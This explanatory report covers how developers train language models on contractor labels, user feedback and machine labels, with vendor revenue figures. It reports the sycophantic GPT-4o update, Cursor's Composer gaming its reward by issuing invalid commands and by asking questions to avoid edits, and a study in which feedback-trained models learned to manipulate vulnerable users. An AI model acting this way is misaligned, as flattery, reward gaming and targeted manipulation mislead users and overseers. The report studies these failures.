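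This pressure also leads some contractors to use AI, which data companies forbid because human expertise is what they sell. One retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail. When her time limit fell from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the tracking software, asked two chatbots for help, and had another rewrite the result to sound more human. A Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI output, according to Futurism. Some of what developers buy as human data is therefore machine-written, and they may not know which part. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often contractors use AI this way.

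### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

Confidentiality agreements prevent workers from describing their projects, and many never learn which developer they work for. Developers disclose some information in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the models' training sources, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic's privacy page also mentions data from crowd workers.

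The card for Claude Opus 4.8 says Anthropic uses data platforms to hire people for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Anthropic commits to using platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and its contracts with them include standards for workers' wellbeing. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also has a section on crowd workers.

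The clause about crowd workers in the Opus 4.8 card doesn't mention rubrics, tasks or environments, although Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies. Such purchases could fall under the "public and private datasets" that Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists as a training source. An outsider who relied on the clause would conclude that people mainly compare answers and test for safety, and would miss the specialists who write the tasks.

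## Users' ratings and behaviour as training data, 2025 to 2026

Developers also train models on feedback from users, whom they don't pay. Some of this feedback is explicit, as when a user clicks a thumbs-down button to rate an answer. The rest is implicit: the developer infers a judgment from something the user did for another reason, such as correcting a line of code or asking the same question again. A count of the labels a developer buys leaves out both kinds, just as it leaves out the exam questions and bug reports used to train DeepSeek-R1.

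### How clicks, edits and complaints become training signals

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so a developer can't use it directly as a comparison. The developer can instead train a reward model to predict the click, by lowering

loss = − [ s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p) ]

where s is 1 if the user approved of the answer and 0 if not, and p is the predicted probability of approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a report from Meta, checked how much this format loses. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and marked it 1 or 0 according to the labeler's choice. A reward model trained on these single verdicts was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on full pairs. The verdicts came from paid labelers, so the experiment tests the format and not the quality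 of users' clicks.

Accepted code suggestions work in a similar way. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

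0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01. For the same amount of programming, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Acceptance is also a hasty judgment, because a programmer can accept code that looks right and discover later that it doesn't work.

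An edit contains more information than a click because it includes the answer the user wanted. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, learns from edits. When the assistant makes a suggestion, a program records the code on either side of the cursor. After the programmer moves on, the program records the code now between those two sides as the correct answer. A language model trims this text to the length of a useful suggestion, and automatic checks remove faulty code and passwords. Tencent fine-tuned its model mainly on 50,000 of these examples. Over five months of refining the process, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

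The assistant's share of all code written rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Tencent had also trained the model to recognise when to suggest nothing, so part of the higher acceptance rate may come from fewer unwanted suggestions. Dong and colleagues warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround. Their method suits programming better than creative work, where there is often no single correct result.

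In ordinary chat, users most often give feedback through follow-up messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that the Tülu team also used. Users tried again with a correction or clarification in 26.5% of messages and expressed praise in 1.25%. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the unsatisfactory answers in light of the complaints, then trained it by DPO to prefer each rewrite to the original.

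An OpenAI model rated Llama's answers above ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards. Training on rewrites made without the complaints gave 46.3%, so the complaints accounted for about six points of the gain. The method also depended on reward models to filter out poor examples, and nearly all of the improvement disappeared without them.

Praise can be misleading too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Reading the conversations, they saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Training a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones gave mixed results.

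Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in response to complaints. Compared with training on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the original request alone, this mostly improved results on a test of short questions but lowered them on a test of longer, more detailed ones. They suggest that complaints often reveal wishes the user hadn't stated, and that learning to guess such wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

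### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the change in training.

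OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted combination of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

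A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays exactly the same. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but suppose that

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user-rating score

and that someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer gets a primary score of 1.0 and a user rating of 0.2, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
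|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary signal prefers candour by the same margin in every row, but at a weight of 0.4 training rewards flattery.

The thumbs data was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no test that removed only the thumbs reward.

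OpenAI's checks before the launch failed for related reasons. The updated model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a small trial with real users, but such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they were likely to share the new reward's bias. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

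The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to the judgment of expert testers. It also planned to run trials with volunteers before some releases and to announce even small updates more clearly. OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses user feedback, with more weight on long-term satisfaction, but did not say it would stop training on it.

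### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues provide cleaner evidence of the effect of user ratings, because they varied the weight on those ratings and kept the other reward weights fixed. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week.

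The reward model was trained on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. Only 0.1% of messages get a heart, so collecting that many takes about 100 million messages, and only a company with a very popular product could repeat the experiment. An answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most users never react to anything. Nevertheless, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

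The team then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with different weights on predicted hearts. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgments. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
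| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The gain for the middle version is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent, although one person may send many.

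The models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average message. When one user typed gibberish, the version that gave hearts the most weight replied with a farewell four times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

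Annotators' judgments still received most of the weight, even in the third version. The researchers relied on the safety reward in particular to counter a bias in the heart reactions, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one.

### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Meta trained on a fixed collection of past reactions, but Cursor keeps collecting new ones. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and in 2025 Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next training step. The speed matters because the training method requires data on how users respond to the current model. Anthropic's weekly comparisons served a similar purpose in 2022, but Anthropic had to pay for them.

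In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor applied this approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours. Composer still learns mainly in simulated coding environments, but live use adds the person giving the instructions, who is the hardest part to simulate.

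In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the post doesn't give the underlying rates or the size of the test. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

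Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training, because people with real work to do object to results that would pass a benchmark. That holds only if the reward captures their dissatisfaction. In the second case the reward didn't, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code.

### What users can and cannot judge

Users know what they meant by a request, while a labeler or a model has to guess. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how useful this knowledge is. They had a model insert errors into good answers, for example by removing the condition from a command that deletes inactive accounts, so that it deletes every account. Another model then tried to improve each answer, with or without feedback on the error. They repeated the test with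 real complaints from chat logs.

| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |

They then looked at cases in which the large model had fixed the problem only with the help of feedback. A stronger model judged the corrected answer to be better in 55% of the cases with planted errors, but in only 34% of those with real complaints. This might explain some of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results, since they also used models to judge the answers. The figures for real complaints are less reliable, because the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator on those cases, though it agreed strongly on planted errors.

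User feedback can replace some of the work of labelers who guess what a request meant or whether an answer met it. It also provides a constant supply of realistic prompts. But one user's complaint doesn't always apply to others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. When they used a model to sort real complaints, it classified only 48% as reasons to change the answer for everyone.

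Users can't reliably judge an answer they have no way to check. Meta's reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. A patient may appreciate a clear, kind answer about a drug without knowing that the dose is dangerous, which is why developers pay physicians to write grading criteria. Programmers can check more because they can run the code, but an edit may count as a success even though it contains a security flaw that goes unnoticed for months.

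Users also normally judge only one attempt at a task, whereas methods such as GRPO learn by comparing several. Tan, Li and colleagues found in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) that training on the single attempt can leave better approaches undiscovered. They therefore have the model make further attempts from a saved copy of the task and grade them itself, using the user's verdict as a reference point. This requires no extra feedback from the user, but most of the grades then come from the model and can be wrong.

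Users may also give high ratings because a model has manipulated them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones. But if this happened in a product, the manipulated users would give high ratings and the others would have nothing to report, so the developer would need someone other than the users to examine the conversations.

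## Experiments that compare human labels with machine labels, 2025 to 2026

The most direct way to find out what human labels contribute is to compare a model trained with them to one trained without them. Lee and colleagues did this for summaries and chat in 2023, but their machine labeler had already learned to follow instructions, so earlier human work may have shaped its choices. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by taking labels from base models, which have had no post-training. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and one member, Jan Leike, had argued for human labels in 2022.

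### Labels that predict one another

Pre-training text contains a great deal about what people consider true or helpful, but a base model is a poor labeler when asked directly. Llama base models were right about 48% of the time when judging solutions to mathematics problems and 50% of the time when choosing between two chatbot answers, which is no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues therefore label a whole collection together. They look for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others, and in which no two labels contradict each other:

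score = α × Σ log P(label i | item i, all other items and their labels) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets the weight given to predictability relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements to be marked true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. The probabilities below are invented.

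| Labels, in that order | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions, counted in both directions | Score with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | 0 | −21 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The first set of labels matches an ordinary idea of harmlessness, so the labels about code are easy to predict from the labels about lying. The second set marks honesty as good in one case and cheating as good in the other, and it scores far worse. The last set is absurd because it labels everything "true", but it scores highest because each label is easy to predict from the others and the penalty for contradictions is small. The search therefore has to remove contradictions directly as well as penalise them.

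The program begins by labelling about eight items at random. At each step, it picks an item and gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labelled items. If this creates a contradiction, the program tries the consistent combinations of labels and keeps the one with the highest score. It accepts any change that raises the total score. To recover from bad starting labels, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, but less often as the search goes on. With the researchers' settings, it accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

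The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on the resulting labels and tested them on new items.

| Task | Trained on reference or human labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on the base model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a question about common misconceptions true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
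| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

In three of the tasks, the first column of results comes from training on known correct answers, and training on the base model's own labels did almost as well. The chatbot task has no answer key. Each of its training labels was one person's choice from a pair, and the test counted the majority choice of four people as correct. The model trained on its own labels predicted that majority choice slightly better than the model trained on individual people's choices, but people still defined what counted as correct.

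The researchers chose the blog task because people are bad at it. Five annotators, all experienced readers, got only 60% of the test pairs right, so their labels would have contained many errors.

Wen and colleagues write that the results at first looked too good to be true, so they copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on a different base model. To check whether Llama simply tolerates wrong labels, they tested labels with as many errors as the model's own, but placed at random, and these worked substantially worse.

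### A Claude assistant without human comparisons

The largest experiment used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers started with 5,000 pairs of answers and one sentence defining the task, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Only a few of the long conversations could fit into one prompt, so the program divided them into parts, trained a copy of the model on all but one part, had the copy relabel the remaining part, and repeated this for every part. A reward model trained on the final labels then guided reinforcement learning over 250,000 attempts at mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. For comparison, the researchers trained a second assistant in the same way from the human labels Anthropic uses in production.

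The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels are of higher quality. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat.

A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants, and nobody reports asking people which one they preferred. Anthropic presumably trained that reward model partly on human comparisons. If so, its scores probably favored the assistant trained on human labels, which makes the tie more impressive, but the evaluation itself still depended on human data.

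The paper's appendix is less favourable to machine labels. It tests the reward models on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known winners. Reward models based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, did slightly better with 5,000 machine labels than with 5,000 human ones, but those based on Claude 4 Sonnet did better on average with human labels. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Human labels therefore mattered more with the stronger base model in this test, though Wen and colleagues still expect the opposite for future models that far exceed people at the task.

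The result depends on the number of labels. The 5,000 machine labels beat 512 human labels by 15.2% on Haiku and 6% on Sonnet. The method may therefore be the better choice when a developer can afford only a few hundred expert judgments on a subject, provided that the base model already has some competence in it.

### Preferences the model cannot guess

To show where their method fails, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They built pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and asked the base model only which poem was better. The labels were no more accurate than chance. The search finds a standard that is already strong in the model, and nothing in the pre-training text connects good poetry with this person's taste.

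A developer could avoid this failure by writing one sentence about the sun. Preferences that nobody has managed to put into words are harder to handle, and they were the original reason for asking people to compare answers. New kinds of request are also hard, at least until the company decides its policy on them.

Wen and colleagues suggest keeping people in post-training. People would write the principles of a constitution, the search would label which answers follow each principle, and people would then check whether the model has understood the principles as intended. In their Claude experiment, too, someone chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest" and supplied the conversations, but people did not have to make the 5,000 individual choices.

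### What a few hundred dollars buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and machine labels, which does not account for machine labels being much cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, a Georgia Institute of Technology study from November 2026, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues gave both kinds of data the same budget. They trained three open base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to be helpful in chat and to summarise Reddit posts, using supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO.

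The human data came from existing public datasets. For the machine data, a small version of Tülu 3 wrote both the user and assistant turns, using a different persona for each conversation, and then wrote two candidates for the last answer. Alibaba's chat model Qwen3 32B compared the candidates 32 times in random order, and the one it chose more often became the preferred answer.

Banerjee and colleagues put the price of a human comparison at $1.30. A machine comparison cost about 1 cent for chat and 2 cents for summaries, including writing the conversation. Nearly all of that paid for the 32 rounds of judging.

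| Budget | Human comparisons | Machine comparisons for chat | Machine comparisons for summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | About 39,200 | About 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the one people had preferred in the original dataset. With machine data, the models made most of their progress within the first $200 to $400 of spending and then levelled off. Between $400 and $1,000, Olmo's win rate on chat fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suspect that when one small model writes all the data and one judge chooses from it, the trained models soon have little new to learn.

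With HelpSteer3, the best of the human chat datasets, the models barely improved at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, the human data overtook the best machine result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Banerjee and colleagues describe this budget as roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the machine budget. It is 130 times the smallest machine budget, but 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which machine data produced most of its improvement. They tested no human chat budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could have overtaken machine data anywhere in that range.

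For summaries, human data never matched machine data. Llama won 72% of comparisons with machine data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. A small amount of human data made Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well, worse. It won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after 230 human examples, and 53% after 12,000.

When the researchers split $13,000 between the two sources, most of the mixtures did worse than the better source alone, and some did worse than both. The researchers pooled the data without testing whether people could add more by labelling only the pairs that were difficult for the machine. They name targeted human data as a question for later work.

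The price of human labels is an estimate based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to provoke harmful answers, which is a different job from comparing two answers. Varying the price between $1.00 and $1.60 made little difference to the results. A much higher price, such as the $7 to $14 suggested by Lambert's rough figures for Meta, would favour machine labels even more.

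The quality of human data also depends on how it is collected. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, did worse than models without this training. Filtering the data by topic and score didn't help. Reddit users upvote jokes and comments they see early as well as useful answers, and forum comments aren't written the way an assistant would write. The HelpSteer3 data, collected by paying annotators to follow guidelines, was far better.

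### Who judged the outputs

All of these results depend on the judgments of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights. Two of the researchers also judged 50 comparisons per task themselves. For chat, the model's choices matched one researcher's 72% of the time and the other's 76%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. For summaries, the model's figures were 78% and 66%, and the researchers agreed only 60% of the time. With samples this small, each figure could easily be off by ten points. The figures suggest that the model judges no worse than another person, but the test is weak for summaries because the two researchers disagreed so often.

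The judge's instructions may explain part of the result for summaries. The judge had to fail any summary that contained repeated passages or leftover reasoning, or that was longer than the post, and weigh accuracy and coverage only between summaries that passed. Models trained on human data wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, compared with 92 for those trained on machine data, so some may have lost because they failed these checks. But length doesn't explain the whole result, because models trained on the mixtures wrote the shortest summaries and still scored below those trained on machine data alone.

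The machine labels also depend on earlier human labels. Tülu 3, which wrote the conversations, had been trained on human-written answers and on the output of OpenAI's models. Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen3 32B, the judge. The price of a cent per comparison covers only the computing, not what those developers had spent earlier. Banerjee and colleagues therefore give good guidance to a small team that can download finished models. Their experiment can't show that the field as a whole would manage without human labels, because it doesn't remove the influence of the labels used to train the generator and the judge.

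Wen and colleagues come closer to that test because their labelers were base models. In their chatbot task, labels from GPT-4o, which had been through extensive post-training, worked no better than those of individual people, and the base model's labels worked better than both. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data OpenAI used to train GPT-4o may limit its judgment of helpfulness.

Both studies deal with judgments that most people can make in a few minutes, so they give no reason to expect the same result for judgments that only a few specialists can make.

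### Research proposals that experts judge better

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgments of which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal received scores from four of the researchers, who scored it first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

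At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some disagreed about which techniques would work, and some had misread a proposal. After the discussions, preferences that researchers marked as strongly confident matched those of colleagues outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and they limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another expert would agree with the chosen labels 77% of the time.

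The 92 usable comparisons took about 90 hours of expert time. Each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and an hour in discussion on each group of five questions. Christiano's contractors had needed three to five seconds per comparison.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, and the others scored as low as about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so no model did clearly better than guessing, and ranking them would mean little. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of agentic work, which suggests that skill at carrying out tasks doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment.

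Some of the errors arose because the models rewarded proposals for how well they answered the question that prompted them, which Baig and colleagues had told both the models and the researchers not to do. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, where this matters less, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 points. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some and hurt others, because they often picked up shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

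The comparison with people is a little uneven because the experts had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, so some of the gap may reflect how much each side could think. The benchmark also leaves out most of the pairs on which experts were unsure, where a model's advice might be just as good as theirs.

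Models do much better at research judgment when an experiment can correct them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the compute and at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The size of its lead in compute efficiency is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency, but even the low end puts the model ahead. A developer can train this kind of judgment with a program's score, whereas TASTE requires a verdict before anyone has run an experiment.

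### What a label is for

In TASTE, an expert's preference could be a standard for the model to copy or evidence of which project would succeed, and a disagreement means something different in each case. Coyne describes three roles for a label: extending the developer's judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority. These roles separate the two cases because a machine would have to pass a different test for each.

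If the label extends the developer's own judgment, the machine should give the answer the developer would have given. Models already do this for many ordinary requests. In the fixed-budget study, the judge agreed with the two researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. Models fail on the poems about the sun, but only until someone writes the rule down. Their failure on the research proposals is more serious, because they had the experts' written scoring guide and still didn't choose as the experts did. The guide evidently leaves out some of what the experts look for. On this evidence, a laboratory that wanted its own research priorities applied to thousands of proposals would still need its own people to do it.

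A label that serves as evidence of a fact should be judged against that fact. A machine can produce more accurate labels of this kind than the people it replaces, as one did when identifying which blog posts men had written. By Coyne's account, developers should choose these labelers for their knowledge, so a model with more knowledge is the better choice. The same reasoning makes TASTE a weaker test of models. Nobody has carried out its 135 projects, so when a model's prediction about which would turn out better differs from the experts' prediction, the model's might be right. The experts' first-round agreement was 53%, which is a reason not to treat any one expert's judgment as the truth.

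Evidence can also be about what a community thinks. A model might estimate this well, and its graded probabilities represent divided opinion better than a single winning answer does. The model can reduce the number of people a developer has to survey, but the developer still has to survey some people to know whether the estimate is right, and to survey again when opinion may have changed.

Coyne argues that labelers have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Making labels more accurate meets neither condition, and hardly any labels in commercial post-training are collected in a way that meets both. OpenAI screened the InstructGPT contractors for agreement with its researchers, which Coyne classes as extension. Anthropic let its early crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which he classes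 as evidence. Even in jury learning, which he counts as a case of authority, the developer chooses who sits on the jury. Contractors therefore have almost no authority under Coyne's conditions, and little is lost when a model replaces them.

Coyne's analysis of AI feedback shows where authority could enter a process in which models do all the labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, the developer's judgment enters through the choice of principles, and the model's pre-training text provides evidence of what the words in those principles mean. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles, so the model extends that group's judgment instead of the company's. A few dozen sentences from such a group could carry more authority than a million comparisons from contractors.

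This works only if the developer doesn't change the group's decisions. Coyne warns against saying that the public shaped a system when its designers screened the participants or overruled them, because that makes people who never had control seem responsible for harmful answers.

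## Whether reliance on human data has grown, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who compare human and machine labels usually work with a few thousand of each. The companies behind the leading models buy far more human data and seldom disclose how much. Most of the evidence on whether these companies rely on human data more than they did in 2023 comes from the firms that sell it to them, so it is mainly about money.

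### What the vendors earn

Among these firms, Mercor has the best-documented finances. In July 2026, The Information reported from the company's financial documents that it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million. About 91% of the $614 million, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models that other products build on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

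Gross revenue is everything customers pay, before Mercor pays the contractors who do the work. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts contractors' share at 60–70% of gross revenue. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, puts it at about two-thirds. At that rate, contractors would have received around $410 million of the $614 million.

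News stories more often quote a run rate, which is typically one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this can be far more than it has earned in any year. Mercor's run rate was $760 million at the end of 2025, more than twice its revenue for that year. By June 2026 it was $2 billion, which means Mercor took in about $167 million that month. If monthly revenue had grown steadily from December to June, the half-year total would have been about $690 million, roughly consistent with the $614 million in the documents. But revenue may not continue at the current rate, because customers can stop projects at short notice. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

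Figures for the rest of the trade are less reliable. The figure for Scale AI's 2024 revenue comes from a Bloomberg report quoted by ddkang. The Information got the run rate of Handshake, a graduate job site that moved into AI training, from two people familiar with the company's finances. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) gives a round figure for what each leading developer spends on annotation.

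EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* takes the figure for Chinese developers from Forbes, which heard it from two entrepreneurs, who said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Will Depue's *A Stargate for Data* gives a total for all vendors but doesn't show how he arrived at it.

| Date | Who | Amount | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
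| End of 2023 | Mercor | $1 million | Run rate | Sacra |
| 2024 | Scale AI | About $870 million | Revenue for the year | ddkang |
| End of 2024 | Mercor | $34.6 million | Run rate | Sacra |
| 2025 | Scale AI | $2 billion | The company's forecast for the year | ddkang |
| 2025 | Each leading developer | Roughly $1 billion a year | Spending on annotation | Hovde |
| End of 2025 | Mercor | $760 million | Run rate | Sacra |
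| January 2026 | Handshake | $550 million | Run rate, AI training only | The Information |
| First half of 2026 | Mercor | $614 million | Gross revenue for six months | The Information |
| Later in 2026 | Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | Run rate, AI training only | The Information |
| October 2026 | Mercor | $3 billion | Estimated run rate | Sacra |
| 2026 | Six largest Chinese developers | About $500 million a year | Spending with US data firms | EconoTimes |
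| 2026 | All vendors | About $7 billion a year | Estimated total spending | Depue |

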